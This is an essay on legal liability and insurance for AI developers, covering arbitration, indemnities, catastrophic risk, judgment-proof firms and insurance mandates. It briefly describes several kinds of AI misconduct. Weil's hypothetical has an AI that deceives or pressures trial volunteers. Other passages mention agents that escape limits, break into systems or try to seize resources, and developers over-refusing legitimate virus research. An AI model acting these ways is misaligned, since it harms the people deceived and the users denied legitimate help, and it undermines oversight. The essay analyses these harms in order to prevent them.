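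However, a person harmed by someone else's use of an AI system may also have an account with the provider. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claims "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services", and a victim's lawsuit over an attack planned with ChatGPT would relate to those services. Disney similarly argued in 2024, after a woman died of an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in a Disney resort, that her husband had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It withdrew the argument after public criticism. Courts have been wary of clauses this broad. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to apply a customer's AT&T cellphone contract to his dispute with a television company that AT&T bought years later.

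A customer's indemnity could reduce what the developer finally pays, though it does not reduce a stranger's claim. After a catastrophe, the reduction would usually be very small. The startup's $300,000 covers 15% of the injured patient's loss but only 0.03% of a $1 billion disaster. A bank or a large software company could honor a much bigger indemnity, so a developer that sold its model only through such customers could pass on a substantial share of a billion-dollar loss, although no customer could cover a trillion-dollar one.

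These contracts therefore mainly weaken a developer's incentive to prevent routine injuries, the harms courts are best equipped to handle. They do little to reduce its legal exposure to a catastrophe.

### Should legislators void these terms?

Title II of the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill on AI liability, would void many of these contract terms. A developer could not use a contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out "any forum or procedure" or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that its system causes. The same ban would apply to the terms that developers and deployers set for users, and people could sue over a forbidden clause. The bill offers no test for what is unreasonable. A $100 cap on compensation for a death presumably would be, but a cap of 12 months' fees between two companies might not be.

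The bill is also less clear about arbitration than it looks. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause because Congress had not clearly prohibited arbitration, even though the consumer statute gave people a "right to sue" and barred waivers of their rights. Title II comes closer to a clear prohibition because it mentions forums, but an express ban on arbitration, like the one Congress passed in 2022 for sexual harassment claims, would be safer.

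Title II does not mention indemnities. Another part of the bill would let a deployer recover its losses and legal fees from the developer when a court has made the deployer pay in the developer's place, which is the reverse of what OpenAI's agreement provides. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a catastrophe bill that would void any contract that forces others to indemnify a frontier developer, and would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers. The institute's separate product liability bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. The institute argues that small companies now take on risks from models that they can barely test and cannot fix. Colorado has already enacted a narrower rule of this kind for discrimination claims.

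If a state passed the arbitration ban, federal law would probably override it. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected West Virginia's refusal to enforce arbitration agreements in injury and death claims against nursing homes. The ban would also help few victims of a catastrophe, since most of them would not be bound by an arbitration agreement.

The argument for letting businesses allocate liability by contract is that they can assign a risk to a party that can manage it. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for repair. The English court refused to make the carrier pay the mill's lost profits because nobody had told the carrier that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. A model developer may know equally little about its customers. Suppose it has 1,000 startup customers, and each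 year one of the 100 that sell to clinics causes a $2 million injury. If the developer bears that loss and can't tell the startups apart, it has to charge every customer another $2,000 a year, including those that do no medical work. If the medical startups bear it, the cost averages $20,000 each, and those that check their products' output carefully should pay less for insurance.

This reasoning is sound within limits. It does not apply to consumers, who cannot sensibly price the risk of brain damage when they open an account, and it assumes that the startup buys the insurance. If the startup doesn't, the developer has relied on a promise that the startup cannot keep, and has less reason to fix a fault that only the developer can fix. A legislature could address this by making business indemnities enforceable only when the customer has enough insurance or assets to honor them. Developers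 would then have to check whether the companies building on their models could pay for an injury. The 2025 OpenAI agreement does not require that check.

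## Does liability for ordinary injuries also reduce catastrophic risk?

Liability for ordinary injuries reduces catastrophic risk only if the precautions developers take in response also help prevent catastrophes. Some do. For example, a developer might log everything its agents do to defend itself against customers like Sebastian Heyneman, and its staff could use the same logs to trace an agent that had begun breaking into other companies' systems. Other precautions, like the chemical filter in Ellis's case, protect only against ordinary injuries.

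### Precautions that help with both

The table sorts ten precautions by the harm each mainly prevents. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Precaution | Effect on ordinary injuries | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Finds bad advice, such as adding bleach to acid | Finds dangerous abilities, if testers look for them |
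| Logging | Shows who approved a purchase | Helps staff trace an agent that has escaped its limits |
| Incident response | Stops a known fault from hurting more people | Lets staff shut a model down quickly |
| Misuse detection | Catches stalkers and people planning violence | Catches people seeking help with weapons |
| Age checks | Keep children away from unsuitable chatbots | Almost none |
| Crisis referrals | Direct suicidal users to help | Almost none |
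| Bias testing | Finds unfair hiring scores | Almost none |
| Protecting model weights | Small | Keeps attackers from copying a model and removing its safeguards |
| Weapons-related safeguards | Small | Make it harder to get help with a pathogen or nerve agent |
| Care with models not yet released | Small, since they have no customers | Limits the damage from a model that nobody yet understands |

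The sorting is rough because much depends on how a developer carries out each precaution. A developer could ask a model 10,000 questions about household chemicals without learning whether it can design a pathogen, although they could reuse the same testing software and staff to test for that. An age check would make it harder for a banned user to open another account if it required an identity document, but not if it guessed the user's age from their writing.

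### Three ways to spend $50 million

Suppose a developer is considering three measures that cost $50 million each. Measure A, better crisis referrals, would avert $200 million of ordinary claims. Measure B, a team that detects misuse, would avert $60 million of ordinary claims and some catastrophic risk. Measure C, stronger protection for model weights, would avert $5 million of ordinary claims and $500 million of expected catastrophic harm. C could do that by reducing the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points.

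For simplicity, suppose the developer expects to pay every ordinary claim but ignores what it might owe after a catastrophe, which it could never pay in full.

| Measure | Cost | Ordinary claims averted | Expected catastrophic harm averted | Developer's gain or loss | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $200 million | None | $150 million gain | $150 million |
| B | $50 million | $60 million | Some | $10 million gain | More than $10 million |
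| C | $50 million | $5 million | $500 million | $45 million loss | $455 million |

The developer buys A and B but leaves out C, which is worth about three times as much to society as A. It buys B only because the ordinary claims B averts cover its cost. If a fifth of the victims never sued, B would avert only $48 million of claims, and the developer would drop it, losing its protection against catastrophes as well. A would still be well worth its cost. Arbitration clauses and bans on class actions could therefore increase catastrophic risk a little, even though companies write them with ordinary claims in mind.

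Raising damages for ordinary injuries would be a poor way to get the developer to adopt C. C averts $5 million in claims, so courts would have to award ten times the harm before the savings matched C's cost. At that level, the developer would also be willing to spend up to $10 to prevent each dollar of ordinary harm.

Negligence law gives developers even less reason to adopt C if nobody has shown that it works. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards and ran an enormous internet scam. He thinks this would be true even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Many precautions against catastrophe are still research problems, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have adopted them.

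### Work that courts can measure

In the example, the developer can buy one safety measure without giving up another. In practice, the same researchers and managers may have to work on preventing both kinds of harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a person has several tasks and an employer can measure performance on only some of them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may neglect quality or take poor care of the machines. They showed that an employer can do better by paying a fixed wage, even when it has a good measure of one task and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

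Lawsuits provide a measure of ordinary safety because each injury can lead to a claim for damages. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well developers prevent catastrophes, since a year without an engineered epidemic could be the result of either care or luck.

The mathematics shows how a court might adjust for this. Let t₁ be the effort someone puts into the measured task and t₂ the effort they put into the unmeasured one. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more of each. If the person does not mind risk, the best payment for a little more of the measured task is:

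payment = B₁ + B₂ × (change in t₂ for each extra unit of t₁)

If preventing an extra dollar of ordinary harm diverts staff who would have prevented 30 cents of expected catastrophic harm, the formula implies damages of 70 cents for each dollar of injury. If preventing the ordinary harm also prevents 30 cents of expected catastrophic harm, as a misuse team's work might, the formula implies damages of $1.30. Researchers have not measured this effect at AI companies, so a court could not tell whether to lower damages or raise them. The formula also accounts only for deterrence, and an injured person could reasonably object to receiving 70 cents for each dollar of harm.

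Ordinary lawsuits need not draw staff away from preventing catastrophes, because developers can hire more people. They are more likely to draw staff away when few people have the necessary skills or when a release date is close.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to avoid the problem. An employer can give the tasks to different people, or restrict a competing activity instead of offering a bigger bonus. A developer could set up a team to work on weapons risks, with a budget that did not depend on legal claims. A legislature could require developers to protect model weights, so that they could not neglect this work when ordinary claims rose.

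In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls happen often enough for managers to count them, but a refinery can go years without a major explosion while its equipment deteriorates. BP's managers had focused on the smaller injuries more because of the company's own targets than because of lawsuits. Even so, the case shows that a company can get better at preventing common accidents while the risk of a disaster remains high.

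### Customers and bystanders

Customers can also push companies to be safer by refusing to buy dangerous products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses this to explain why some risks need liability more than others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

Trout separates product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt other people. These terms differ from the legal ones. Suzanne Adams's estate could sue OpenAI under product liability, but her death was a non-product accident in Trout's sense because her son was the ChatGPT user.

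Suppose a chatbot subscription is worth $300 a year to a customer, who expects its mistakes to cause her $20 a year of harm. If nobody will compensate her, she will pay at most $280, so the developer has a reason to fix the mistakes even without liability. If the $20 of harm falls on a stranger instead, the customer will still pay up to $300. Without liability, the developer loses nothing by leaving the stranger at risk.

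Trout applies this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A developer that solved it would gain a large advantage over its competitors, so he expects companies to work on it with or without lawsuits. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, and startups under pressure to increase revenue are especially likely to put off that work.

Trout infers from a survey of machine learning experts that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. In the survey, 70% of the experts thought safety research should have more or much more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question included biased AI as an example of the problems to be studied. The survey is weak support for his inference because it recorded experts' opinions about priorities, not what any company spent.

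Trout's account of customers is also too optimistic for some chatbots. Customers can only avoid dangers they notice, and users may enjoy a chatbot that flatters them even as it makes their delusions worse. Because of such cases, which Trout acknowledges, families' suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies may do more good than his general argument suggests.

A catastrophe can hurt customers too. In Trout's example, an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a business's main technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. But nearly everyone who died in an engineered epidemic would be a bystander, and market pressure would do little to protect them. Suits by bystanders, such as Adams's estate and the Tumbler Ridge families, give developers a reason to watch for people who intend to hurt others, so they may do more to prevent catastrophes than suits by users.

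Evidence from other industries fits Trout's distinction. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no measurable effect of product liability on accident rates. Buyers and regulators in these industries already had reasons to demand safety, so lawsuits may have added little.

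Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined harm that falls largely on outsiders. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas companies to post bonds, which made it harder for them to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Boomhower used state records to compare the companies' behavior before and after the change. About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately; these tended to be small companies with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

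The Texas results are good evidence that companies respond when they can no longer leave others to pay for the damage they cause. But the results do not show that liability for one kind of harm reduces another, because the bonds covered the same kind of damage that Boomhower measured.

### Cheap fixes

Weil is among the strongest supporters of using liability against catastrophic risk, but he wrote in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the most cost-effective ways to prevent ordinary harms might not reduce the risk of a much larger one to the same extent. He called this "a failure mode I'm worried about" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), because companies might "iron out" the cases that lead to lawsuits without solving the larger problem.

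In one of his examples, an AI system recruits volunteers for a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures some into taking part. They become ill and sue. The developer could prevent similar suits fairly cheaply by having a person approve every message to a volunteer, but the model would remain as likely to deceive people in other settings. Finding out why the model was deceptive and correcting its training would be harder, but it would probably make the model safer everywhere.

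Weil sees no strong reason to expect developers to get away with cheap fixes, but he offers no evidence that ordinary precautions usually reduce catastrophic risk. In the AXRP interview, he argues more specifically that dangerous systems are likely to cause smaller accidents first. A model might try to seize resources before it was capable of succeeding, or it might aim only to finish one task, whether or not it got caught. Even if a particular model would never fail in a small way, a slightly different version probably would. A developer that could not predict which version would cause harm would have to make all of them safer.

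That argument is more convincing for misbehaving agents than for people who misuse a model. A developer may see many small deceptions before a large one. But someone planning to release a pathogen might get everything he needed from a model that had never caused an ordinary injury, and he would have good reason to avoid smaller crimes that might attract attention. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his approach would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to come with such warnings.

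Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes elasticity as a measure of how closely two risks are connected. If a precaution halves both an ordinary harm and the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If it halves the ordinary harm but cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Weil would make punitive damages depend partly on this number, so that developers gain less from superficial fixes.

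On this scale, Derek Mobley's claim over biased hiring software would score close to zero. Ellis's poisoning might score a little higher if the developer responded by testing its model on chemistry in general, but not if it only blocked questions about bleach. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably score high, because better containment would limit both small break-ins and very large ones. But a company whose only loss is financial may have trouble recovering damages in negligence, so the ordinary claims that could do most to prevent catastrophes may be among the hardest to win.

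### What companies changed after lawsuits

The lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI provide the most direct evidence about AI. On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character Technologies introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

A year later, on October 29, 2025, the company went much further, announcing that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would gradually fall to zero. Minors can still use the app to make videos and stories with its characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

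Character.AI faced growing demands from lawmakers as well as lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025), so it is unclear how much Garcia's suit alone contributed to the ban. The ban came 13 months after she sued, by which time others had also filed suits. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how well the company could identify minors.

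In the announcement, Character Technologies also said it would establish an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes*, the lab's focus was AI entertainment. Research on keeping an invented character within limits might have wider uses, including reducing catastrophic risk, but those were not its main purpose.

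OpenAI responded to the Raine family's suit on the day they filed it, August 26, 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises weighed heavily on it. It planned to improve how it blocked harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Law. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. ChatGPT might first give someone a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented, Information Age reported.

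OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Its *Update on mental health related work* describes notifications that warn parents when a teenager may be in danger, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The notifications have almost no bearing on catastrophic risk. The tests may be relevant, because a person seeking help with a weapon could also try to wear down a model's safeguards over hundreds of messages. But OpenAI would have to run similar tests on weapons questions to find out whether those safeguards weaken too.

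These changes look much more like measure A than measure C, as one would expect from suits over suicides. We can therefore learn little from them about how developers would respond to suits over misuse or intrusions. Character.AI is a particularly weak test because an entertainment company has less influence on catastrophic risk than a frontier model developer.

Developers have also taken precautions against catastrophe without a lawsuit forcing them to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it followed its own safety policy by strengthening the protection of its model weights and adding safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer may therefore buy measure C because its leaders fear a catastrophe or want to protect its reputation, even if ordinary claims would not justify the cost. These motives can weaken when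 a competitor is about to release a better model.

### Refusing questions and hiding incidents

Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to take precautions that cost more than they are worth. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. American service members on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but relatives treated there can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences, along with hospital closures on military bases, to estimate that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the extra care given to patients who could sue did them little good.

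A chatbot developer can protect itself more cheaply by having its model refuse to answer. Character.AI's ban applied to every minor, including those who had not been harmed. If a developer blocked all questions about dangerous viruses, vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, which could even make catastrophes worse. A determined attacker might turn to an open-weight model instead.

Hiding incidents is a more serious danger, because engineers need to know about small failures to prevent large ones. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, its owner sued the manufacturer. The lawsuit began to reveal damaging information about how the owner had run the plant and how the manufacturer had checked its work. Trout recounts that other nuclear companies then pressed the two sides to settle, and they abruptly did. The settlement stopped more information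 from coming out. But the industry's fear for its reputation also led nuclear companies to create an inspection body that raised safety standards.

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), including lawyers, insurers and the technical experts who investigate break-ins. They found that companies often put lawyers in charge after an attack so that attorney-client privilege would keep the findings out of court. Some lawyers told the investigators not to recommend improvements, and strictly limited who inside the company could see their conclusions. An AI developer that handled a near miss this way might pay the victims promptly without its safety team ever learning what went wrong.

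## Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe?

The largest AI developers could probably pay $20 billion in damages, but victims could not count on any of them to pay $1 trillion. Some smaller companies cannot even pay for routine injuries. This affects safety as well as compensation, because a company has less reason to prevent losses it will never have to cover. The hypothetical developer that decided against stronger protection for its model weights ignored catastrophic liability altogether. A real developer would take some account of that liability because it could lose its own assets, but it would have no financial reason to consider damages beyond what those assets could cover.

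### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell analyzed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that its model will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But victims can collect no more than the developer's $20 billion, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $20 million a year. Its shareholders would lose their investment, but limited liability protects the rest of their wealth.

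The developer will therefore spend no more than $20 million a year to remove the risk, although removing it is worth $1 billion a year to society. If removing it costs $300 million a year, the developer would end up $280 million a year worse off, while society as a whole would be $700 million better off.

More generally, let p be the probability of the accident, H the harm and A the developer's assets. Under strict liability:

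expected liability = p × (the smaller of A and H)

Once H exceeds A, further increases in H make no difference to the developer. Suppose the developer could either halve the chance of the catastrophe or install an emergency shutdown system that halves the damage. Either would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. The developer would pay up to $10 million to halve the chance but nothing to halve the damage, because it would go bankrupt whether the damage was $1 trillion or $500 billion. Weil similarly argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm got once the damages exceeded its assets and insurance.

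Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company in this position. Suppose the best available precaution halves the risk, and a court would find the developer negligent for not taking it. Under strict liability, taking the precaution cuts the developer's expected liability from $20 million a year to $10 million, which saves it $10 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full $20 million. This advantage disappears if the court doesn't know that the precaution exists or works.

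Trout mentions a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard noticed in 1990. The risk of bankruptcy makes precautions cheaper for a company, because money it spends on safety is money its victims can't collect if it goes bankrupt. If the company has a 50% chance of ruin, its victims in effect pay for half of its safety budget. With a 0.1% chance, they pay for a thousandth, which is too little to matter for rare catastrophes.

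### Who could pay $20 billion?

Trout put the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at $20 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. He then used financial information from mid-2025 to ask which AI developers could survive a judgment of that size.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay for a catastrophe, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to have enough cash, but Trout thought they might raise it if the disaster did not scare off investors. He considered xAI better able to pay because it controlled a huge supercomputer and had Elon Musk's backing, although Musk would have no general duty to pay its debts.

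Those figures are badly out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion and OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Their valuations had also risen sharply by February 2026, when both announced new investment and SpaceX bought xAI. The last column applies Shavell's reasoning to a 0.1% yearly risk of $1 trillion in harm, treating each company's valuation as the amount its owners could lose.

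| Developer | Valuation in Trout's assessment | Valuation in February 2026 | Most it would spend each year to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $730 billion, before $110 billion of new investment | $730 million |
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $380 billion, including $30 billion of new investment | $380 million |
| xAI | $80 billion | $250 billion | $250 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $20 billion in a single funding round, so Trout's doubts about whether they could pay that much no longer hold, although his conclusion about the smaller startups still does. Growth has also given the leading developers more to lose. Anthropic's figure in the last column would have been only $60 million at its earlier valuation. Under the same law, a company worth more than $1 trillion, such as Alphabet, would have reason to spend the full $1 billion, fifty times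 as much as the $20 billion developer.

However, a valuation reflects the profits that investors expect, not the cash a company holds, and investors would expect much less from a company whose model had just caused a catastrophe. SpaceX might also be able to protect its rocket business from victims' claims if it runs xAI as a separate company. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives two comparisons. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, which OpenAI could probably now pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

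Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care, although he earlier argued that it was. He does not think Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, the race for market share matters more. Developers also underinvest in safety research because competitors can use the results, and each would rather the others paid to protect the industry's reputation. If he is right, making developers richer or better insured would not be enough to make them careful.

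### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can also be judgment-proof for routine injuries. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but the business was failing anyway. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million.

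An investment company called Smirks and Pangs won the December auction for the chatbot platform. Its bid was worth over $32 million, and Disney bid another $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the platform was cash, according to The News International (2026). The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

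The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address what would happen to the families' lawsuits. But Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner could run the same chatbots without taking on the old injury claims, and the families would have to seek payment from whatever the company has left after the sale.

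Under general bankruptcy law, a family's position would depend on how far its case had got. A family that had received its settlement money in the spring would probably keep it, because a bankrupt company can usually recover only payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. A family still waiting for its settlement would join the other unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family that had not settled would also have to establish what its claim was worth. The bankruptcy would pause lawsuits against Character Technologies, but it would not normally protect other defendants, so families that had sued Google and not settled could continue against it. They might also collect from Character Technologies' liability insurer, if it had one.

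To take invented figures, suppose a failing startup has $40 million left for unsecured creditors, who include families with claims worth $150 million and suppliers owed $50 million. Each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $2 million. A large verdict against a failing startup may therefore be worth little, which is why Garcia's decision to sue Google mattered.

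In 2026 the threat of damages was also a weak deterrent, because the owners of Character Technologies had so little left to lose that another $10 million claim would hardly have changed their prospects. The company had banned minors from open-ended chats almost a year before it filed, when it still had more to lose.

### What insurers cover now

Liability insurance can pay victims even when a company has no money of its own. Trout describes three types of policy that might cover an AI injury. Technology errors and omissions insurance can cover a customer's losses from faulty software, such as an agent that makes an unauthorized payment. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage. Some cyber insurance may cover a security flaw that an AI agent creates. If Ellis sued the hardware chain over the drain-cleaning advice, the chain's general liability insurer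 would probably pay his $60,000.

Few of these policies were written with AI in mind. Insurers call coverage "silent" when a policy neither promises to cover AI nor excludes it. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, and Trout reports that brokers expect existing insurance to cover most of the AI harms seen so far. But insurers have not charged for much of this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found a likely mismatch between how businesses and insurers see the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents.

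Insurers have begun to exclude AI instead. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to many insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that by April state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It argues that many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. If the hardware chain's policy had such an exclusion, the chain might have to pay Ellis from its own funds or drop the chatbot. A few specialist companies, including Armilla AI and Trout's employer, offer policies that explicitly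 cover AI.

Insurers have good reason to worry about many businesses relying on the same model. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If the businesses all use one model and the same fault would cause all their losses, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion to cover the claims. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of business deployments.

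Existing insurance policies cover very little catastrophic AI harm. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that they exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Per-claim limits would cap the payout for any catastrophe not excluded. Insurers are reluctant to cover even much smaller liabilities. Trout writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar suits they face. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors.

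### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the benefit would go to its victims, but a legislature could require it. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $30 million would halve the chance. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the company's expected liability from $10 million to $5 million, so the company won't buy it. If the company had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so spending $30 million on the precaution would save the company $50 million in premiums.

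This works only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. It also depends on liability, because a company that would never have to pay for a harm has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point in comments on a California report that suggested insurance by itself could make companies bear the cost of their risks.

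Weil would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer whose model could give expert help with pathogens would need much more coverage than one whose model could only summarize documents. Trout reports that Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had exhausted its own assets. That would limit moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, because the developer would lose its own money first. Weil's system would also need independent testers, since developers would save money whenever a test failed to find a dangerous capability.

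Insurance cannot bring the developer's expected costs close to the expected harm in the trillion-dollar example. Adding $20 billion of insurance to the developer's own $20 billion would raise its expected costs from $20 million a year to $40 million, still only 4% of the expected harm. Trout therefore puts less weight on the money insurance would provide than on what insurers might do to limit their losses, such as inspecting developers and refusing to cover those without basic safeguards. He compares two ways to design an insurance mandate.

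| Feature | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum coverage | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Usual catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurance from the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
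| Effect on safety, in Trout's view | Little | Much larger |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude catastrophes from coverage if they can, and wait to learn from claims what to charge. The biggest technology companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries with little independence to challenge them. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose $2 billion on a single policy, so it could not safely wait for claims. It would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and watch a handful of developers closely.

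Finding that insurer is difficult. Technology errors and omissions policies usually cost between 0.3% and 3% of the maximum payout. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI coverage, and he expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, which could return any surplus to the developers and borrow their engineers. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Some proposals would add public money or cap liability, as the United States does for nuclear power.

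Even $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar loss. The narrow mandate might still prevent some catastrophes if the safeguards against a $2 billion loss also work against much larger ones. That may be true for a cyberattack that spreads from one company to thousands. It is less likely to be true for an engineered epidemic, because an insurer would owe the same $2 billion whether it killed a thousand people or a million.

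Trout compares the two mandates on safety, but the broad mandate looks better for compensating victims. If the law had required Character Technologies to carry $100 million of insurance for injuries to users, the families could have drawn on roughly twice what the auction raised, while the narrow mandate would have given them nothing. Many states require drivers to carry insurance for much the same reason, so that victims can be compensated whether or not insurers make drivers safer. A legislature could get both benefits by adopting both mandates, requiring modest coverage from companies whose products might injure individuals and much larger coverage from the few that might cause a catastrophe.

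### Would insurers make AI safer?

Cyber insurance gives reason for doubt. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers have tried for more than two decades to reduce cyber risk, with little success. Companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how common and costly attacks were. The data they had became outdated as attackers changed tactics. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

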